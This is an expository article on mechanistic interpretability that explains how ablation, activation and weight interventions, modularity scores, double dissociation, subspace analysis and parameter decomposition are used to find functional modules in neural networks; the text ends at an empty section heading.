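# Combining causal evidence from weights, activations and outputs to identify functional modules in neural networks

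## Weights, activations and outputs: what can be changed in a network and what can be measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the weights produce that behaviour. One of its central tasks is to find the part of a network responsible for a given ability. Such a part is a functional module if it supports one function and researchers can disrupt it without impairing others. Researchers look for modules by changing weights, by replacing activations (the values a network computes while it runs), and by testing which abilities fail together.

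Interventions on weights and on activations often identify different components. Suppose a language model has learned to follow the instruction "answer in French". A few early components respond to the instruction and send out signals, a middle component adds these signals together and passes on the sum, and late components raise the probability of French words. A researcher who copies weights from this network into a similar one that lacks the ability may well single out the early components. One who overwrites activations during a run may single out the middle component, because all the signals pass through it. Both results can be correct. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies upstream signals, although its own weights do little to implement the ability.

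### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is in the hundreds in small models and can be in the tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A final step converts the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

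Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that a running sum travels up through the network at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

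$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

and unrolling this over all the layers gives

$$h_{\ell} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the stream is a sum, researchers can take out the term that belongs to one part and let the rest of the network run. The terms are not independent, though. Every later part takes the sum so far as its input, so removing an early term also changes the terms that come after it.

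An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. At every position, a head computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. It weights other positions by how well their keys match the query at the current position, then adds the weighted mix of their values to the stream. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "keys" and carry over the information that the subject is plural, which favours "are" over "is". The learned numbers that control where a head takes information from are separate from those that control what it takes and how it adds that to the stream.

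The MLP works on each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each hidden unit is a neuron, which measures how well the stream matches one learned pattern and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of labour roughly as attention routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs transforming features and recalling facts.

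The learned numbers in these matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the values the network computes from the weights on a particular input, including the stream, the queries and the strength of each neuron. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers with two layers and one head per layer. One of these has 135,424 weights and a stream 64 numbers wide, so a 24-token input produces 1,536 stream values after each layer, and these values change with the input. The outputs are the probabilities for the next token and the text that results from them. Researchers usually summarize the outputs with a single measure, such as accuracy or the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong answer.

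An experimenter can change a network's weights or activations and then measure its outputs. A changed weight stays changed for every input and at every token position, whereas an activation can be changed in a single run at a single token position.

### Reading a network and intervening in it

Researchers can also measure a network without changing it. The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. If a probe can predict whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it.

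To find that out, one has to intervene: set some internal quantity to a value it would not otherwise have had, and watch what happens downstream. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of an internal quantity $z$ on an output measure $m$, for an input $x$, as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

Here $z_1$ is the value that $z$ takes in a normal run, and $z_2$ is a value that the experimenter imposes. The "do" means that the experimenter sets $z$. Without it, the formula would compare runs in which $z$ happened to differ, and any other difference between those runs could explain the result.

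A network may not use information that a probe can read from its activations, as Sharma and colleagues showed with small transformers that continue sequences of nested brackets. The brackets are of many types, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe can recover the nesting depth, meaning the number of brackets currently open, from the residual stream. In four harder versions of the task, it accounts for between 71 and 89 per cent of the variation in depth. Yet when Sharma and colleagues removed the direction that the probe relied on, accuracy on distant bracket pairs did not drop at all. Depth is of little help in choosing the bracket type, because "( [ {" and "{ [ (" are equally deep but need different closing brackets. To choose correctly, the model must attend to the matching opening bracket. When they blocked attention from the closing position to that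 one token, accuracy fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a randomly chosen connection.

However, removing the probes' directions from the queries and keys, instead of from the stream, sharply reduced attention to the matching opener. The probes had been fitted to the output of the final block, after the attention step, which may be why removing the directions there did no harm. So "not used" is safest as a claim about one place in the network. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance does not prove that information is unused, since a redundant copy may take over. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports activations that change the answer when swapped, although probes recover little about the count from them.

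### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

The most common intervention is ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and running the rest of the network as before. The awkward question is what to put in its place, since a network has no blank setting. Zero is the obvious choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value with no special claim to be neutral. A head's output can be split into its average over some reference set of inputs and its variation around that average:

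$$o(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$ and so removes only $\delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) concludes that the two procedures test different notions of importance. Suppose a head adds between 4 and 6 units along some direction, 5 on average, and later layers have adapted to receiving about 5. Setting the head to zero may severely degrade the output even if the variation between 4 and 6 carries nothing of interest. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) favors mean ablation because it lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation.

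The mean depends on the reference set. If every input in the set calls for a person's name, the average still carries the information that a name comes next, so the ablation tests only for information that distinguishes one name from another. Resample ablation inserts the part's value from a different input, often one that differs from the original in a single respect. The part really does produce this value, but the value carries information about the wrong input, so it can push the network towards a wrong answer as well as removing information that supports the right one. Optimal ablation, a less common variant, inserts the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

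Experimenters can ablate directions and connections as well as heads and neurons. To ablate a direction $u$ of length one, they subtract the stream's component along it, $h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$. To ablate a connection between two positions, as in the bracket experiment, they set its attention weight to zero. They can also ablate by changing the weights, which in a special case is equivalent to changing the activations. Setting a head's output matrix to zero has exactly the same effect as zero-ablating the head on every input.

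Ablation leads to two definitions that recur throughout the subject. A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the part is removed. It is sufficient if the behaviour is restored when the part alone is restored or kept. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. For a set of parts $S$ and a performance measure $M$, averaged over test inputs,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{full network})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but}\ S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{full network})}.$$

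If a network gets 90 per cent of answers right when intact, 27 per cent without $S$, and 72 per cent with only $S$ intact, then $S$ has a necessity of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.8. These scores must be interpreted relative to chance accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, a network that guesses still gets half right, so even an indispensable part will score only about 0.5 for necessity.

A part of a network can be necessary for a function without being sufficient for it, and the reverse is also possible. If two heads do the same job, either may be sufficient, but neither is necessary. If a function depends on one head using another's output, both heads are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Even a necessary part may not be specific to the function. The table that turns tokens into vectors is necessary for everything the model does, so it isn't the module for French. A claim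 about a module therefore also requires selectivity, meaning that disturbing the part harms its own function much more than others.

### Circuits and superposition

Many behaviours depend on several parts of a network in sequence. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. For example, the induction circuit uses two attention heads to continue repeated patterns, so that given A B C A B, it predicts C. The first head, in an early layer, adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the final B, the query of the second head, in a later layer, matches positions that contain information about B. The second head therefore attends to C and raises the probability that C comes next. A circuit need not be a functional module, since its heads may also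 take part in other behaviours.

It is uncertain which parts of a network to treat as units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network. One explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is French" or "is a surname") than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with five features in a space of two dimensions. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours.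 A network can tolerate this interference if the features are rarely active together. Superposition occurs in toy models, but for large language models it remains a hypothesis. If it holds there, ablating one neuron removes part of many features at once, and a better candidate for a module may be a subspace, a set of directions that each involve many neurons.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers get weight-level evidence by analysing, masking, removing or transplanting learned parameters, and use it to study where an ability is stored. They get activation-level evidence by replacing or removing values during a run, and use it to study which parts the signal passes through. Activation patching, for instance, copies a part's activation from one run into another. For output-level evidence, they record which tasks improve, fail or stay the same, with or without an internal change, to study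 how a part contributes to behaviour.

Changing weights and changing activations can give different results for the same component because an activation depends on both the component's own weights and everything upstream of it. Copying the activation of the middle component in the French example therefore also carries over the effects of the early components. Copying its weights carries over only its rule for combining inputs, which has nothing to combine if the early signals are missing.

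Two networks can produce identical outputs through different internal computations, so a test score alone does not show which part of a network performs a task. Researchers can measure outputs after ablation to show that damaging one part impairs French but not arithmetic, while damaging another does the reverse. This pattern, called double dissociation, is evidence only about the tasks tested.

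## What counts as a functional module

Researchers use three criteria to decide whether part of a network is a module: dense connections among a group of neurons, similar behaviour within the group, and double dissociation. These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same network, largely because only double dissociation involves removing parts of it.

### Clusters in the weight graph

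One approach comes from the study of social and biological networks. Treat each neuron as a node and each weight as a link, with the weight's absolute size as the link's strength, and look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed a measure of how strongly a network divides into such groups. It became known as the modularity score $Q$, and *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes it as by far the most used measure of its kind. For a division into groups $c$,

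$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right),$$

where $e_c$ is the share of all link strength that lies inside group $c$, and $a_c$ is the share of all link ends that belong to the group's nodes. If the links joined nodes at random, about $a_c^2$ of the strength would fall inside group $c$ anyway, so $Q$ measures the excess over chance. Suppose a network splits into two equal halves and 80 per cent of the link strength lies within the halves. Then $Q = 0.8 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.3$. Putting every node into a single group gives zero.

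To score a whole network, researchers search for the division with the highest $Q$. Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* made this search much faster. A network has so many possible divisions, however, that some will score well by chance. In an example from *Comparing community structure identification*, the best division of a random network with 128 nodes and 1,024 links scores 0.208. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, traced such scores to chance fluctuations in the links, which the large number of possible divisions magnifies. A $Q$ of 0.2 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of random graphs of the same size and density.

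A more basic objection is that a neural network is not simply a weighted graph. Researchers have to choose how to turn weights into link strengths, and the function the network computes does not determine that choice. For example, some neurons output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network still gives exactly the same output for every input, but the link strengths change, and $Q$ generally changes with them. The graph also leaves out signs and biases. Two strong connections may cancel each other, and a large negative bias may keep a neuron's output at zero for every input while its links still count in full.

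So a high $Q$ describes a network's wiring, and linking it to function requires further evidence. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, cite earlier experiments in which groups of neurons failed to specialise even though very few connections joined them.

### Neurons that behave alike

Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by function instead of wiring, and they distinguished two kinds of functional similarity. Two neurons are similar upstream if they respond alike to inputs, and similar downstream if they affect the outputs alike. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two neurons that both respond to a loop at the top of the image would be similar upstream, but different downstream if one raises the score for 9 and the other the score for 8. If one neuron responds to a loop at the top and another to a loop at the bottom, but both raise the score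 for 8, they would be similar only downstream.

The simplest upstream measure is the size of the covariance between the activations of neurons $i$ and $j$ over $K$ inputs:

$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|.$$

A downstream counterpart compares how the output scores $y_o$ would shift if one nudged each neuron slightly:

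$$S^{\text{down}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|.$$

Lange and colleagues added a second upstream measure, based on sensitivity to small changes in the pixels, and a second downstream one, based on how the two activations jointly affect the training error. They used each of the four with and without normalisation, which makes eight measures.

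They then trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. For every hidden layer and every measure, they treated the similarities between neurons as links in a graph and searched for the division with the highest $Q$. The upstream measures usually produced similar groupings to one another, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the upstream and downstream groupings. Training narrowed this gap only slightly.

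Lange and colleagues concede that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller on other tasks. But the definitions allow the two groupings to differ in any network.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, raised $Q$ more than any other technique they tried. They had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many neurons. (In separate experiments, dropout also made weight graphs easier to cluster.) The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within a cluster became near-copies of each other, presumably so that one could replace another that was switched off. Lange and colleagues remark that this has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

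The parts of a module do not have to resemble each other. The two attention heads of the induction circuit respond to different things and write different information to the residual stream, and they can continue repeated patterns only because of these differences. A cluster of near-copies is hard to test, since the network may work normally until an experimenter has removed almost all of them.

### Double dissociation

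Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when they studied patients with damage to different parts of the brain to learn whether two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. In a well-known example, a patient known as H.M. could repeat a short string of digits normally after surgery but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, K.F., whose damage was elsewhere, could barely repeat two digits but learned new material at a normal rate. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for this kind of pattern in 1955 (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*).

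In a neural network, the experimenter does the damage. Suppose a model answers questions in French and solves arithmetic problems, and that ablating two of its parts gives these (invented) accuracies:

| | French | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 90% |
| Part A ablated | 30% | 88% |
| Part B ablated | 86% | 35% |

In the row for part A, French collapses and arithmetic survives, which is a single dissociation. This is not enough to show that A is the module for French, because French might just be more easily disrupted by any damage. In the row for part B, arithmetic collapses and French survives, which rules out that explanation.

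It also matters that the scores cross over within each column. French is worse without A than without B, and arithmetic is worse without B than without A. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, shows why comparing the two tasks within each row is not enough. Suppose that both abilities draw on one pool of neurons. Ablating 10 of them leaves French at 85 per cent and arithmetic at 60, and ablating 40 leaves French at 20 and arithmetic at 40. The rows seem to show a reversal, because French is the better task after the small lesion and arithmetic is the better task after the large one. But the larger lesion is worse for both tasks, and a single shared resource can explain the scores if arithmetic declines steadily with damage while French declines little at first and then sharply.

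Even a crossover double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate machinery. Davies treats the step from double dissociation to separate modules as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. One of his examples, taken from Shallice, is a pair of patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, but nobody would say that the two locations have different visual modules. A double dissociation can also arise when two parts both contribute to both tasks, in different proportions.

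Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, analyses a network that David Plaut built in 1995 to model reading. Removing connections between the letters and a hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" neurons, which refine a word's meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Both sites processed both kinds of word, but concrete words had richer representations in this model and so relied more on the clean-up neurons.

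Double dissociations can also arise by accident. In small networks, a single neuron may contribute so much that removing it changes the outputs arbitrarily, and Bullinaria found that the apparent double dissociations in his simulations disappeared as he added hidden neurons. He did find a genuine one without modules, between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and explained them as the two tails of a bell curve of performance. Making hundreds of random lesions and reporting the two most opposed almost guarantees a double dissociation. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the parts first and then measuring the damage on new inputs, preferably in several separately trained networks.

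With a neural network, unlike a patient, the experimenter knows exactly what is missing. The table above directly establishes that both parts are selective, which is most of what a functional module requires. The objections above apply mainly to the stronger claim that French and arithmetic use wholly separate mechanisms.

### Two computations spread over every neuron

An ablation also requires a decision about what to ablate, and neurons may be the wrong choice. Let $a$ and $b$ be the results of two independent computations, and suppose that a network stores them in two neurons as

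$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Later layers recover the results as $a = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. If an experimenter sets $h_1$ to zero, the later layers receive $(a-b)/2$ in place of $a$ and $(b-a)/2$ in place of $b$. Each result is halved and mixed with the other, so both computations fail. Both also fail if the experimenter ablates $h_2$. But removing the activations' component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ sets $a$ to zero and leaves $b$ unchanged.

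The same thing can happen with a thousand neurons if a dense rotation mixes the two computations so that every neuron carries a little of both. Each neuron then responds to the inputs of both tasks and affects the outputs of both, and ablating any sizeable set of neurons harms both. There are no modules by any neuron-level criterion, but someone who knew the rotation could switch off either computation and leave the other intact.

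If we rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the outputs stay the same, apart from some details of normalisation. A computation therefore need not align with individual coordinates of the stream. Within an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so an arbitrary rotation would change what the network computes. Single neurons are therefore more likely to be meaningful units than single coordinates of the residual stream.

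Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network of this kind is modular and that researchers have been looking for its modules at the wrong level. They transform the activation vector $h$, which has $D$ entries, with a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the modularity score) and cut the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = \left[\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,\right], \qquad d_A + d_B + d_{\text{res}} = D.$$

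Block $z_A$ should carry what only function A needs, and block $z_B$ what only function B needs. The residual block $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else, including anything the two functions share.

How modular the network is then depends on how much freedom $Q$ needs to separate the blocks. At the strictest level, which Saha and colleagues call unit-level modularity, $Q$ may only reorder the entries of $h$, so each block is a set of neurons. At the next level, orthogonal modularity, $Q$ may be any rotation, and the blocks are subspaces at right angles to each other. The loosest level, linear modularity, allows any invertible matrix whose distortion stays below a limit. Each level includes the one before it, since every reordering is a rotation and every rotation is an invertible map.

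The loosest level helps when a network writes $a$ along one direction and $b$ along another at 45 degrees to it. Subtracting the component along the first direction also removes part of $b$. An invertible map can use the two directions as coordinate axes, so that setting the first coordinate to zero removes only $a$. Distortion is limited because this separation becomes more sensitive to errors as the angle between the directions shrinks. Distortion is usually measured by the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any direction. It is about 2.4 for two directions at 45 degrees and about 115 at one degree, where small errors in the activations can make the separation unreliable.

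### The recurrent-network test

Saha and colleagues ran their clearest test on recurrent networks, which carry a vector of activations from one time step to the next. Each network had 256 neurons and had learned 11 simple tasks from neuroscience. In the Anti task, the network receives a stimulus in one direction and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it receives two stimuli and must report the stronger one. The two tasks share no computational step, so they are a favourable case for finding modules.

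For each network, Saha and colleagues fitted $Q$ so that a simple linear readout could solve Anti from $z_A$ and DM1 from $z_B$. Then came the causal part. At every time step of 500 new trials per task, they computed $z$, set one block to zero, converted the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. They summarised the damage in a double dissociation index,

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_1, \Delta^{\text{sel}}_2) - \max(\Delta^{\text{col}}_1, \Delta^{\text{col}}_2),\; 0\Big),$$

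where $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation should impair, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the drop on the task that it should spare. The French and arithmetic table gives $\min(0.60, 0.55) - \max(0.02, 0.04) = 0.51$. The example with one common pool of neurons scores zero, because the large lesion costs arithmetic 50 points and the small one costs it only 30. In general a positive index guarantees that both columns cross over.

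The networks came in two versions. In one, the neurons used the softplus function, whose output is always positive. In the other they used tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. The scores for Anti against DM1 were:

| What $Q$ may do | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Select sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Apply a bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The neuron sets in the first row come from ranking neurons by how much more their activity varies in one task than in the other. A direct search for better sets raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So the softplus networks have modules that can be found neuron by neuron, while those in the tanh networks appear only in rotated or slanted coordinates. The tanh modules are also weaker. Their score of 0.47 means that the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger unintended drop by 47 percentage points, compared with 59 for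 plain sets of neurons in the softplus networks. The dip from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from the fitting procedure, because every rotation is also an allowed invertible map.

The choice of activation function matters because it affects whether computations can share neurons without interfering. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found clusters in tanh networks that were "not aligned to unit axes". They attribute this to the network placing computations in perpendicular subspaces to keep them from interfering. If activations can never be negative, two patterns of activity are perpendicular only when no neuron is active in both, which pushes each computation onto its own neurons. With tanh, positive and negative products can cancel, so two patterns can be perpendicular while sharing every neuron. *Single-unit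 activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports similar differences on other tasks, with tanh networks following different paths of activity from networks whose neurons cannot go negative.

In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Even rotated subspaces scored close to zero, as did sets of neurons, while invertible maps with 15 dimensions per block scored about 0.28. The highest possible score was about 0.37, because guessing between the two possible answers gives 50 per cent accuracy and an intact network reaches only about 87. Ablating the motion subspace reduced motion accuracy to 51 per cent, roughly chance, and left colour accuracy at 84 per cent.

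Ablating the residual block in these networks lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so motion and colour judgements also rely on something outside their own subspaces. The networks have two modules and some shared processing, which a sharp double dissociation alone would not reveal.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also report that content separates from style in vision models, and syntax from semantics in language models. Their abstract describes these as dissociations "under subspace ablation". They fitted $Q$ on examples that matched in one respect and differed in the other, such as the same scene in two artistic styles. Then they took new images or sentences, kept one block of coordinates, and checked which items lay closest together. They did not run the rest of the model with a subspace removed, so this evidence is of a different kind from the evidence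 for the recurrent networks.

By that standard the separation is strong. In the vision model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When $Q$ could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1, which means almost no separation. The language models showed a similar pattern. The main exception was the ResNet family of vision models, where style hardly separated.

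Retrieval of this kind shows that one block contains information about style and that the other contains much less. Like a probe, it does not show whether the network uses that information. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in the strength of the motion or colour signal, yet ablating those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that the vision and language models still need a behavioural test, for instance of whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition and spares judgements of texture. Until someone runs such a test, content and style are separable representations in these models and only candidates for functional modules.

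### Could a flexible search find modules anywhere?

A random graph can be divided in so many ways that the best division looks modular. Subspaces may look modular for the same reason, since a general linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers.

Testing a map on new trials can show whether it fits only quirks of the trials used to create it, because such a map would have no systematic effect on new trials. But new trials of the same tasks cannot show whether the map reveals a division in the network or imposes one, since an imposed division might also generalise.

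Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test whether flexibility alone could produce a dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, they compared each fitted map with 100 random maps that stretched space by the same amounts but in different directions. The fitted maps averaged 0.26 and the random ones 0.0009. When they shuffled the correct answers before fitting, the average was 0.01. These results rule out flexibility alone as the explanation. The controls are not very demanding, though, because a random subspace, or one fitted to meaningless labels, will usually miss the directions that matter for either task.

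Pairs of tasks that overlap are a harder control, because the labels are correct and the relevant information is present. One pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the two stimuli, which requires the same comparison plus memory. Another was DM1 and a version in which the network must also ignore a distracting input. Saha and colleagues reported each pair's best score over all the subspace sizes and distortion limits they tried, which gave the search the best chance of finding a module. No pair scored above 0.052, while Anti and DM1 scored 0.70 and 0.47 on the same terms. This suggests that the search can't produce a high score for any distinction it is given.

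The safeguards were looser in the vision experiments, where some fitted maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Even so, shuffling the labels reduced retrieval scores to chance, and an attempt to separate a digit image's exact content from its category failed, as it should, because the content determines the category.

The controls don't establish what a subspace is for. The index covers only two of the eleven tasks these networks had learned. Driscoll and colleagues lesioned clusters of neurons in networks trained on 15 tasks and found one cluster that mattered for all the tasks with a delayed response and for no others. Comparing just one delayed task with one immediate task could have produced a clean double dissociation and led an experimenter to name the cluster after that one task instead of the delayed response. The subspace for Anti could likewise support a step that other tasks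 use, and testing this would require the same ablation on the nine tasks not used in the fit.

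## Evidence from the weights

The modules that Saha and colleagues found are subspaces of activations. Some weights must write to such a subspace and others must read from it, so a module should also be visible in the weights. Researchers can look for it by analysing the weights without running the network, or they can intervene by masking, removing or transplanting some of the weights (as in weight patching) and measuring how the output changes. As with activations, only an intervention gives causal evidence.

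Reading the weights is not enough, because a weight's effect depends on the activation it multiplies. The weights determine how the network would respond to every possible activation, but most of those activations never occur. A strong connection contributes nothing if it comes from a neuron that stays at zero, and a matrix may respond strongly to a direction in the residual stream along which real text never produces activity.

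### Clusters and masks

Daniel Filan and colleagues clustered the weight graphs of neural networks in work published from 2021 on. Filan (2024) reports in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that trained networks usually divide into clusters more clearly than untrained ones, and often more clearly than networks with the same weights shuffled.

Filan lesioned the clusters to find out whether they do anything, and compared the damage with that from lesioning random groups of the same size in the same layer. Some clusters were important by this test, but not all. The test doesn't show whether an important cluster is selective for a particular function.

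Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, were less encouraged. They measured how much of a matrix's squared weight lies within clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

Dividing a network into two clusters at random keeps half of the squared weight within the clusters. The best division the clustering algorithm found in an image classifier kept about 60 per cent. Clustering an ordinary network after training therefore did little to separate its parts.

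Next they added a reward for high $C$ to the training objective, with the clusters fixed arbitrarily in advance. This clustered the weights very well. A small transformer, for example, learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely clustered. But the reward did not make the clusters specialise in function. In the image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in a network trained without the reward also specialised in classes. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry problems, clusters hardly specialised with or without the reward. The reward did lead to smaller circuits in the image classifier, which makes such a network easier to study even if its clusters are not functional modules.

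In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) started from the function instead. They froze a trained network and learned a mask for one subtask at a time. The mask keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts only the mask and favors keeping few weights. In one experiment, the network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. The masks for the two sums shared few weights, so the network had apparently learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder.

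Such a mask is an intervention, but it has two weaknesses. It can only keep or drop whole weights, although a single weight may serve several computations. The search for a mask may also find a subset of weights that solves the subtask differently from the full network. Parameter decomposition is meant to address both weaknesses.

### A matrix as a sum of simple pieces

The most developed version of the method comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

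$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A rank-one matrix takes the component of its input along one direction, $v_c$, and outputs a proportional amount along another, $u_c$. The sum can contain more of these subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method also handle superposition.

Take a layer that multiplies its input by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}}_{B},$$

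and suppose that only three inputs ever occur:

| Input | Output of $A$ | Output of $B$ | Output of $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (6, 6) | (1, −1) | (7, 5) |

The input (1, 1) needs only $A$, and (1, −1) needs only $B$. A mask on individual weights could not separate $A$ from $B$, because both contribute to every entry of $W$. For example, setting the two 1s to zero changes the output for both inputs.

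Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements on a decomposition. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, and each should be simple. Each input should need as few subcomponents as possible, and any set that includes the ones it needs must give the right output for that input.

Many useless decompositions sum to $W$. For example, splitting $W$ into its two columns also gives two rank-one matrices, but then all three inputs require both. The method must therefore use data as well as weights, because which decomposition uses the fewest pieces depends on which inputs occur.

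The requirement about sets is there to prevent cheating. The input (3, 1) needs both $A$ and $B$, so one might be tempted to invent a special piece for it,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 0.7 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (3, 1) into (7, 5) on its own. Adding $-C$ as a fourth piece keeps the total equal to $W$. Now every input needs just one piece. Keeping only that piece gives the right output, and so does keeping all four. But if we keep $C$ and $A$ for the input (3, 1), we get (13, 11). So $A$ was not really irrelevant to this input, and the decomposition fails.

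With enough specialized pieces, one could build a lookup table with an entry for every text in the training data. The table would reproduce the network's outputs without showing how the network computes them. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both.

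### How the decomposition is trained

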